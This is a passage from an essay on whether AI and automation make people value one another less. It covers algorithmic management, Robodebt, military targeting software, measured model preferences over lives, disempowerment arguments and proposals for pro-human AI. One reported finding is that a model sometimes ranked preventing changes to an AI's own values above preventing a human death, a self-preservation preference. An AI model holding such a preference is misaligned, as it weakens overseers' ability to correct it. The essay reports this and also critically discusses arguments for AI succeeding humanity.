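A machine may also stand between colleagues, by assigning their shifts and scoring their work. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (2024), by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 people, using both experiments and field data. Employees were less motivated to help others when algorithms did management tasks than when humans did. The same happened when algorithms worked alongside a human manager, though the effect depended on the type of task. The researchers attribute the drop in motivation to objectification, or seeing other people as tools.

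That is close to what Kant warned against, and it does not require anyone to dislike their colleagues. As in the robot studies, though, the explanation is less certain than the effect, because researchers can't randomly assign how much people objectify each other. A simpler explanation may be that workers expect software to count parcels but not favors. Someone who stops helping for that reason is responding to an incentive and might start again if the software gave credit for helping. Wharton Human-AI Research, a center at the business school where one of the researchers teaches, describes the result as workers being less likely to help. That is not quite the same as wanting to help less, since people often help colleagues out of habit or because they will need help later.

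Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Algorithmic management diminishes status* that being managed by software also lowers a worker's standing in other people's eyes. As with the Ascent scale, ranking someone low does not mean seeing them as disposable, but people may find it easier to ignore complaints from workers whose employer did not consider them important enough for a human manager.

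### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person had earned each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only their earnings for the whole year. The system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

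Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years before. If she couldn't, or never saw the letter, the government would treat the resulting debt as real and could send debt collectors.

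The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The software did little more than division and subtraction, so it was not AI in any modern sense. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 cases a year, often asking employers for pay records. At its height, the new system sent out roughly that many letters in a week. It also removed the officer who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

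Officials were responsible for nearly everything else. They chose to treat an average as proof, although staff had earlier used averages mainly as a last resort. They moved the burden of proof onto people who were often poor, ill or without records. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet said no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department did not file one and continued the practice. Clerks applying the same rules by hand would have produced the same false debts, but in smaller numbers.

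It is harder to say whether automation made officials care less. They had promised large budget savings, and the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, went on television in 2016 to warn people who owed money that the government would track them down and they might go to prison. That sounds like prejudice against people on benefits, which can exist without automation. But the system let senior officials pursue hundreds of thousands of people without hearing from them. By contrast, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who dealt with the cases, repeatedly told her superiors that the department was charging people money they did not owe. This contrast fits Bandura's theory, although Taylor also had less to lose than her superiors if the scheme failed.

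### Targets on a list

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that software that selects people to kill reduces them to data and then acts on the data, which they call digital dehumanization. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied that a machine might spare more civilians than a soldier would. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can wait to be sure of a target because it doesn't need to protect itself.

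Better aim does not determine how many bystanders an army is willing to kill, though Arkin may be right about the errors soldiers make in panic. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It reported that officers often approved a target in about 20 seconds, and that early in the war commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target. If the report is accurate, software supplied the names and made it possible to approve them in seconds, but commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

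### Do language models value some lives more than others?

An AI system that stands between people could also introduce its own bias about whose lives matter more. A charity that asks a language model to rank appeals for help might favor some nationalities even though nobody there chose to. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones.

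They did not get these figures by asking for them. They gave the model two outcomes at a time, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and asked which it preferred. It could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, which is a score that is higher the more often the model prefers it. The chance of choosing x over y is

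P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to another, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the effect-size formula.

For each country, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

An exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two countries' curves have the same value. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life matches e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a) American lives.

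This formula can turn a modest preference into a large ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5, every σ is 1, and b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life, but the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 79% of the time. It would also choose ten American lives over one only 79% of the time, so the number of lives affects its choices surprisingly little. The ten-to-one ratio may reflect this insensitivity to numbers as much as a low weight on American lives.

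The question is also ambiguous, because a model asked which "state of the world" it prefers may compare two pieces of good news without assuming that the people in the other option will die. A person can be happier to hear of a rescue in a country with poor hospitals than in one with good hospitals and still think every life equally worth saving.

Requiring a model to choose can also make it express preferences that it doesn't express when it can answer neutrally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Other models also often decline to choose when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about stated preferences, and the share of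 neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

However, a model may answer "no preference" because it was trained to, and a charity with one place left has to choose someone. Always breaking ties in favor of the same group would still be unfair. But tie-breaking can't explain why a model would prefer one Japanese life to five American ones, unless the model ignores the numbers or misreads the question. So the forced choices are evidence of some kind of bias, but the exact exchange rates between lives deserve little trust.

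Later tests give more reason to distrust the exact rates. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the model was supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no particular task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and the order of outcomes involving human lives was among the less stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when the task was a news article or a Reddit post.

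The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, has since tested newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Its *AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries by how trustworthy a model rates them and how positively it rates their influence. These rankings don't show how the model would weigh their citizens' lives, since it could rate a government as untrustworthy and still choose to save the people it governs.

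*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such preferences affect a model's other behavior. Seven recent models gave consistent rankings of policies and of lives by country, religion and species. Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told it that if it won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other AI models compared pairs of these texts without knowing which outcome the writer had been promised.

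| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model had ranked high | A prize it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" | Called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to and worse for a harmful cause, so the judges could detect a difference in effort. But the models did not write noticeably better to save the people they had ranked highest. This counts against the idea that the rankings work like human desires, which people work to satisfy.

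It is less reassuring about a model that decides who gets help, because then the choice itself does the harm. A charity worker who asks a model to rank two appeals is asking much the same kind of question as Mazeika's team did, and the answer can send money to one family instead of the other even if the model has no desires. The worker may also pick up the model's bias, as people did from the image generator's pictures of financial managers. Researchers could test for this bias by giving models realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality and comparing which ones get the money.

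## Will people whose labor is no longer needed be valued less?

A company that directs its warehouse workers by software still needs them, so it has to pay them enough to stay, and it loses money when too many are ill. If robots could pack every order for less, the company would lose both reasons to look after its workers. Two works from 2025 argue that something similar could happen to most people in most countries, because AI may come to do nearly all the work that governments and companies now need people for.

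### The argument from need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about large organizations such as states and corporations.

1. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service.
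2. AI will become better or cheaper than people at almost all of this, and competition will push governments and companies to use it.
3. They will then gain less from keeping people healthy, educated and content. People will also lose the means to insist on it, since a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers.
4. Elections, laws and moral conviction will not fully make up for this.
5. So governments and companies will look after people less, and in the worst case many people will be unable to meet their basic needs.

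The evidence that institutions look after people because they need them is mostly historical. Kulveit's group cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and soldiers. A government that wants a skilled workforce builds schools, and one that wants its soldiers to obey can't treat their families too badly. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley technology firms, which did their employees' laundry and gave them gourmet meals because good programmers were hard to find.

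The prediction about AI is less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. As of August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had found no widespread displacement of American workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

If AI replaces most workers, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that this would weaken citizens' influence, because a government funded by AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who also have less to bargain with if they live on its payments. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies heavily could fall behind its rivals. They also doubt that jobs people prefer to leave to humans would help much. For example, parents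 may always want human teachers for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to fund schools.

These are claims about power, which can change independently of attitudes. A finance ministry could close schools because educated workers no longer bring in revenue, without anyone there thinking less of the children. A chief executive might come to despise the people she laid off while the courts still made her company pay the taxes that support them. To show that people will come to be seen as disposable, the argument must also show that when people are no longer useful, others will believe they no longer matter.

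Drago and Laine offer some support for that step by citing the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values change when its technology does. In his account, farming societies therefore came to accept rigid hierarchies and male rule, and industrial societies moved away from them. But Drago and Laine also list the moral changes that followed the Enlightenment as a separate cause of better treatment, alongside wealth and incentives, and expect AI to affect those changes in complicated ways. If moral conviction helped improve the treatment of ordinary people, some of it might survive after the incentives have gone.

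People could also come to value others less after neglecting them. Officials who cut support for people they no longer need might think less of them afterward, as Rai's participants thought less of a stranger they had imagined hurting for money.

### Does being needed protect people?

Slavery shows that institutions can need people's labor without looking after them. When the cotton gin made American planters need more field hands, they bought more enslaved people. Sugar planters in Jamaica depended entirely on enslaved Africans, but many reckoned it was cheaper to buy a new worker than to raise a child. Slave ships landed roughly a million Africans on the island, and traders sent some of them on to other colonies. Yet only about 350,000 enslaved people lived there when Britain banned the trade in 1807.

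As the ban on the slave trade approached, and more so after it took effect, planters offered enslaved mothers rewards and lighter work because they could no longer count on buying replacements. They had always needed labor, but until then they could easily replace any particular laborer. Being hard to replace therefore seems to protect people more than doing work that others need. The modern slaveholders whom Kevin Bales described fit this pattern. The precedent is worrying because AI could make individual workers easy to replace long before it makes human work unnecessary.

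Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a mathematical model of when employers use force. In the model, an employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes it costly to refuse him, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. He then offers a worker a contract. She can turn it down and leave, but he will hurt her on the way out. For her, leaving is worth

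ū − g,

where ū is what she could get elsewhere and g is the harm he can do. If she could get 100 elsewhere and he can do 30 worth of harm, he only has to offer her a deal worth 70.

If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and her effort determines a, the chance that the work succeeds. The employer can't rely on punishment alone to get effort out of her, so he also pays her when the work succeeds. A threat worth 30 lets him cut that payment by 30, but he saves the money only when he would have had to pay it. If the work succeeds half the time, the threat saves him 15 on average. If it succeeds 80% of the time, it saves him 24. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort. He adds to it until one more unit of harm costs him as much as it saves:

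ηχ′(g) = a.

Here ηχ(g) is the cost of being able to do harm g, and χ′ is the rate at which χ rises. The cost factor η is high where the law protects workers and low where it permits slavery.

It follows that employers coerce workers more when the workers' effort is worth more, so a worker is worse off with a more productive employer. Employers also coerce workers more when those workers have worse options elsewhere. A shortage of workers can therefore either increase or reduce coercion. Suppose a plague kills a third of a region's peasants. Less grain comes to market and its price rises, so a landlord gains more by forcing each surviving peasant to work hard. But other employers are also short of workers, so a peasant gains more by running away. Coercion increases only if the shortage raises the price of grain by more than it raises what peasants could get elsewhere.

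After the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe but intensified in the east. As *Contagious coercion* (2023) recounts, the economist Evsey Domar attributed the eastern serfdom to a shortage of labor, but the historian Robert Brenner objected that western Europe lost a comparable share of its people. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the outcomes differed because western serfs could leave for the towns, whereas eastern serfs had fewer places to go. The model shows only that this explanation is coherent. Better evidence that demand for labor can increase coercion comes from nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could prosecute workers who broke their contracts. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers did so more often when demand for labor rose.

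The model implies that if machines did the same work as people, employers would gain less by forcing people to work, but people would also have worse alternatives and so be easier to force. Once human work was worth nothing, nobody would have a reason to force anyone to work. Workers could then leave freely, but they might get nothing elsewhere and be left destitute.

### Caring for people who can't contribute

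Many societies also look after people they don't need. Care for children and old people is weak evidence of this, because children will grow up to work, while old people vote and have already paid taxes. Care for people too severely disabled to ever work or vote is stronger evidence. At Man Bac in northern Vietnam, archaeologists found the skeleton of a man who lived almost 4,000 years ago. He was paralyzed from about adolescence and could have done little or nothing for himself, but he survived for around another ten years. His community, which lived by fishing, hunting and keeping some animals, must have fed, cleaned and turned him for all that time.

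One grave can't show how common such care was, and other societies have abandoned infants or old people when food ran short. In modern surveys from 23 European countries, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found much the same order of concern in every country: most for the elderly, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least for immigrants. If people cared about others in proportion to what they produce, the elderly would rank near the bottom.

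People seem to care more about whether someone is to blame for needing help. Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen (2014) described welfare recipients to Danes and Americans, who live under very different welfare systems. When the description made clear whether a man was unlucky or lazy, the two groups gave nearly the same answers, and both were far more willing to help the unlucky man. People would presumably see someone who lost his job to an AI system as unlucky, at least while they remember that he had a job.

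That sympathy might not extend to his children if they never work. Jared Celniker and colleagues (2023) asked people about a medical scribe whose employer had to keep paying him after software took over his work. People thought him less competent but more moral if he kept doing the job, even though his work no longer added anything. They valued his effort for itself, which suggests that people may think less of someone who has stopped trying because there is nothing left for him to do.

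The claim about power and the claim about attitudes lead to different predictions about public spending. If a government's incentives change but people's attitudes don't, it would likely cut schools and job training first, because these no longer pay for themselves. It would have no new reason to cut care for adults with severe learning disabilities, because that care never paid for itself. If people also come to value one another less, that care would likely shrink too.

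### Countries that live on oil

Drago and Laine name their argument after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than expected. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on income from such resources. Such a government doesn't need an educated population to fund it, so it may see little reason to build schools. Drago and Laine argue that governments that rely on income from AI will likewise have little reason to invest in people.

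| Country | Income from resources | How ordinary people have fared |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Just over $8,000 per person a year (1995–2014) | Infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, and most people remain very poor |
| Oman | Just over $8,000 per person a year (1995–2014) | Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Norway | About 30% of government revenue from oil | Among the highest living standards in the world, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person |

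Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s, so neither need for labor nor democracy explains why Omani children did so much better. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. Fear of revolt explains why he spent the money but doesn't show that he cared about the people who benefited.

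Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They think Norway is hard to copy. However, a country like Denmark or Canada already has the institutions Norway had, so it would not have to build them quickly after AI arrived.

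Political scientists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took the profits from foreign companies. If they are right, the damage depends on who collects the money, and AI profits that went to many shareholders or to a public fund might do less harm than profits that went to a few officials and firms.

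The treatment of foreign workers in the Gulf states is even harder to reconcile with the argument from need. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and they do nearly all the work in private companies. The economy would stop without them, but for decades many could not change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens, whose labor the economy hardly needs, get free health care and secure government jobs because they belong to the nation and the rulers want their support.

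How rentier states treat people seems to depend more on power and membership than on whether the state needs them. That is only partly reassuring about AI. A sultan has to fear a revolt because he relies on human soldiers who might refuse to fire. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear, and Kulveit's group makes the same point about police and armies. A ruler who could put down any revolt without human help would have less reason to look after people than the ruler of any oil state has had so far.

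### Automation and hostility to outsiders

Losing work to machines may also change how people regard each other, well before anyone is treated as useless. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), by the psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, reports 12 studies with more than 31,000 people. In seven of them, which used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. Surveys can't show that one caused the other, since some people may worry more about everything. But in an experiment, automation led people to discriminate more against immigrants when choosing whom to lay off.

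Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that people worried about automation saw immigrants as a greater threat, both to jobs and resources and to their values and way of life. Turning immigrants away does not reduce the threat that robots pose to jobs. This result is hard to reconcile with Jackson, Castelo and Gray's finding that thinking about robots reduced prejudice, even when people read about robots taking jobs.

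Studies of real voting support the more pessimistic finding. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) estimated how exposed each part of the United States was to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed. A town that makes cars is much more exposed than one that depends on a hospital. They found that Donald Trump gained more support in the more exposed areas in 2016, and calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not risen in the years just before the election. The calculation assumes that nothing else set those areas apart, which is doubtful because they were also losing jobs to imports.

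Some people in a town gain from robots while others lose, and regional averages hide this difference. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) therefore estimated how exposed individuals were to robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They based each person's exposure on the jobs that people of the same age, sex and education held in that region before robots spread, and on how easily machines could do those jobs. They didn't use people's current jobs because robots might already have pushed some of them into other work. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties.

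Many of these parties campaign against immigration, but a vote for one is a poor measure of regard for immigrants. A laid-off welder may choose such a party because it promises to protect his factory. Nicole Wu's analysis of a 2016 American election survey offers more direct evidence. It found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to want limits on immigration as well as on trade. All of this evidence concerns how people at risk of losing their work regard outsiders, who may be the first to suffer, rather than how others will regard the people who lose their work.

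### People who welcome a successor

Some writers question human worth more directly by arguing that AI should eventually replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that humans should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, wrote in announcing a 2023 talk that "we should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". The writer Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future.

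The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most explicit argument for replacing humans with artificial beings in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that people should provide a much better world for future generations if they can do so at fairly small cost to themselves. Artificial beings might live far better lives than humans do. If so, he concludes, "we should engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to them.

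Under Shiller's proposal, humanity could die out by having no more children, so nobody would have to be killed, and his conclusion doesn't depend on people being useless. He could think that every living person matters a great deal and still believe that future artificial beings would matter more. But his argument implies that humanity has what Kant called a price, since a better replacement would make up for its loss.

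Critics have raised several objections to this view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a civilization of brilliant machines might contain nobody who feels anything, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Faggella and Shiller could agree, since they want successors whose lives are worth something, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine has experiences. Giving way to machines without knowing this would risk losing everything of value and gaining nothing in return.

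Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), which does not mention AI. He imagined wise and kindly aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans, and humans who agree with them. He suggested that the right question to ask those humans is "Which side are you on?" In his view, people may be loyal to humans without first proving that humans are the most valuable things in the universe.

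One objection to valuing people out of loyalty to humanity is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page made a similar complaint at a party when he called Elon Musk "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. Williams answered the general objection by arguing that people cite shared humanity as a reason to include others, as when they say that an enemy is still a human being, whereas racists cite race as a reason to exclude people. His answer works well among humans, but it would work less well if AI systems could suffer, because loyalty to humans could then become an excuse for ignoring them.

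Sutton's version has a simpler weakness, since an event can be inevitable without being good. If, as Moravec argued, humans should bow out when they can no longer contribute, it is hard to see why a patient with dementia should not bow out now. Moravec didn't say so, and he was writing about the species. But anyone who accepts his reason needs to explain why it applies to humanity as a whole and not to individuals.

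### Worth that never depended on output

Pope Francis believed that many people already judged others by their usefulness. In *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013), he described a "throwaway culture" in which people are "not the 'exploited' but the outcast, the 'leftovers'". These outcasts closely resemble Zygmunt Bauman's redundant workers. uCatholic's *Pope Francis criticizes throwaway culture* quotes a later address in which he summed up the attitude as "I use you as much as I need you." Church Life Journal's *The Cure for a Throwaway Culture* adds that, in Francis's view, this exclusion usually comes from unconscious practices rather than deliberate oppression, so his account describes treating people as disposable better than it describes hating them.

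In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV responds to the fear that AI will make people worthless by arguing that their worth never depended on what they produce. In Catholic teaching, that worth comes from God, who made every person in his image, so no machine can take it away. People who don't believe in God need a different reason to think that a person's worth doesn't depend on their work.

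Some secular moral theories protect people only if they have something to offer others. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier derived moral rules from the bargains that self-interested people would strike with each other. He accepted that such rules don't protect people who have nothing to offer, including some people with severe disabilities. If AI could do everything people do, nearly everyone would have nothing to offer the AI's owners. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum treated the exclusion of disabled people as a reason to reject theories of this kind. She argued that people owe each other the conditions of a decent life whether or not they gain from it.

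Philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor thinks the standard used to compare people with machines already does harm. In a 2024 essay in *Noema*, she objected to calling AI "superhuman" because it performs tasks better than people do. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor argues that outperforming people at tasks amounts to surpassing humanity only if being human consists of completing tasks. When a nurse sits with a dying patient, finishing sooner would not be better. Vallor thinks people who accept the measure have already lowered their idea of themselves, whatever machines turn out to be able to do.

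These replies concern how people ought to value each other, so they can't refute a prediction about how governments and companies will behave. But people's beliefs about how to value each other can affect what a government is able to do. In 1940 and 1941, German officials and doctors gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom Nazi propaganda presented as a burden on those who worked. Many of their relatives protested. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached that if the state may kill people for being unproductive, nobody will be safe once they grow old and weak. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, probably in part because of the unrest. Hospital staff went on killing patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation, until the end of the war.

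## How should AI be built if it affects how people regard one another?

In January 2026, about 90 activists, religious leaders, union officials and political commentators met in New Orleans to agree on what they wanted from AI. Some were progressives and others supported Donald Trump. The organizers deliberately left out the AI industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report by The Verge. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, released the result as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

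### What the pro-human movement asks for

The Declaration has 33 principles in five groups.

| Group | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; widely shared profits |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Labels on AI-generated content; no emotional exploitation of children |
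| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Privacy rights; no legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

The Declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the text that the Future of Life Institute published from the New Orleans meeting, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature doesn't show support for every principle. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls the movement an "immune response" to a race to replace humans.

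Most of the principles concern who controls AI and who is liable when it does damage. At most five bear on how people regard one another. One would require AI to identify itself as artificial, another would require labels on content that people could mistake for human work, and a third would forbid designs that hook users through flattery or attachment. A fourth would stop people who deploy AI from using it as a "liability shield", the way the manager in Bandura's theory uses a consultant when she tells herself the consultant drew up the list. The fifth would protect family, friendship, faith communities and local ties, which mostly connect people to those they already count as "us". None of the 33 principles addresses regard for outsiders, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell software that shows a manager her 200 warehouse workers as a column of costs.

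The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, added a statement that calls work "an essential element of human dignity". That view gives employers a reason to keep people in jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with Pope Leo's claim that human worth never depended on what people produce, because it would seem to imply that people who can't work have less dignity.

The principles are popular, at least in the abstract. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% of 1,004 likely American voters preferred AI under human control, while 10% preferred fast progress with light rules. But the first option also included protections for children, privacy and relationships, and the question left out any drawbacks of these protections.

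### Making machines look like machines

In the same poll, 78% of voters agreed that AI should identify itself as artificial and not claim experiences it doesn't have. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Kim and McGill's experiments give another reason to keep machines distinct from people, since machines that seemed to have feelings made humans seem less human. A label would not have prevented that effect, because participants already knew they were watching a robot or reading about AI. If Kim and McGill are right, a company would have to change the design itself, for example by removing the sympathetic tone from a virtual assistant that handles billing.

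Removing that tone has drawbacks. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they learned an AI had written them. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that software playing a cooperation game got more cooperation from people than human players did when people thought it was human, but not when they knew it was software. So even labelling an AI can take away part of a benefit, and a colder style would probably take away more.

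Honesty is reason enough to label AI. The case for giving it a colder style depends on an effect that no independent team has replicated, so it is most convincing where warmth adds little, such as answering billing questions. Warmth may be much of what makes AI useful to someone practicing a difficult conversation with his father.

Humanlike machines could also change what people expect from each other. A companion chatbot is always available and never needs a favor, so someone used to one might find a human friend demanding. In 2025 Reinecke and Earp, with three colleagues, proposed a way to study such expectations. Participants would rate how far a relationship, such as friendship, should involve care, fair exchange, authority or sex, both with a human and with an AI. Researchers would then test whether these ratings predict how other participants morally judge particular acts, such as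 a friend making fun of someone's sadness. If researchers repeated the ratings every few years, they could see whether people had begun to expect less care from human friends, or to offer less.

### Mediating disagreements

Some researchers use AI to bring people closer together. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which looks for statements that people who disagree can all endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

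1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

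The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people, in which participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. They did so 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine, but not in groups that talked without a mediator.

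The voting rule determines how much one person's objection counts. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Statement | Each of four members | Fifth member | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

A majority vote and a rule that maximizes the average both pick A, while a rule that protects whoever is worst off picks B. The same research group tried both the average and the worst-off rule in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine uses a form of ranked voting, which would pick A here. If the statement is about whether to close the fifth member's workplace, choosing a rule means deciding whether the others may accept his loss for the sake of what they gain. The round of criticism gives him some protection. Tessler and colleagues report that after this round, the machine tended to give minority views more weight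 than their numbers alone would justify.

The experiments measured agreement on issues, not regard for people. Two neighbors can agree about the voting age and still dislike each other. Group members also never deal with each other directly. They send their opinions to the machine and get a statement back, which protects them from social pressure but, as Tessler and colleagues concede, may do little to build trust or empathy. Lowe's cricketers befriended men of other castes by playing alongside them and relying on them to win, and the machine offers nothing similar. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues for much the same reason that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

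Others object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that whoever chooses the training data and the voting rule has already decided what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues worry that a system designed to win approval from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements that offend nobody.

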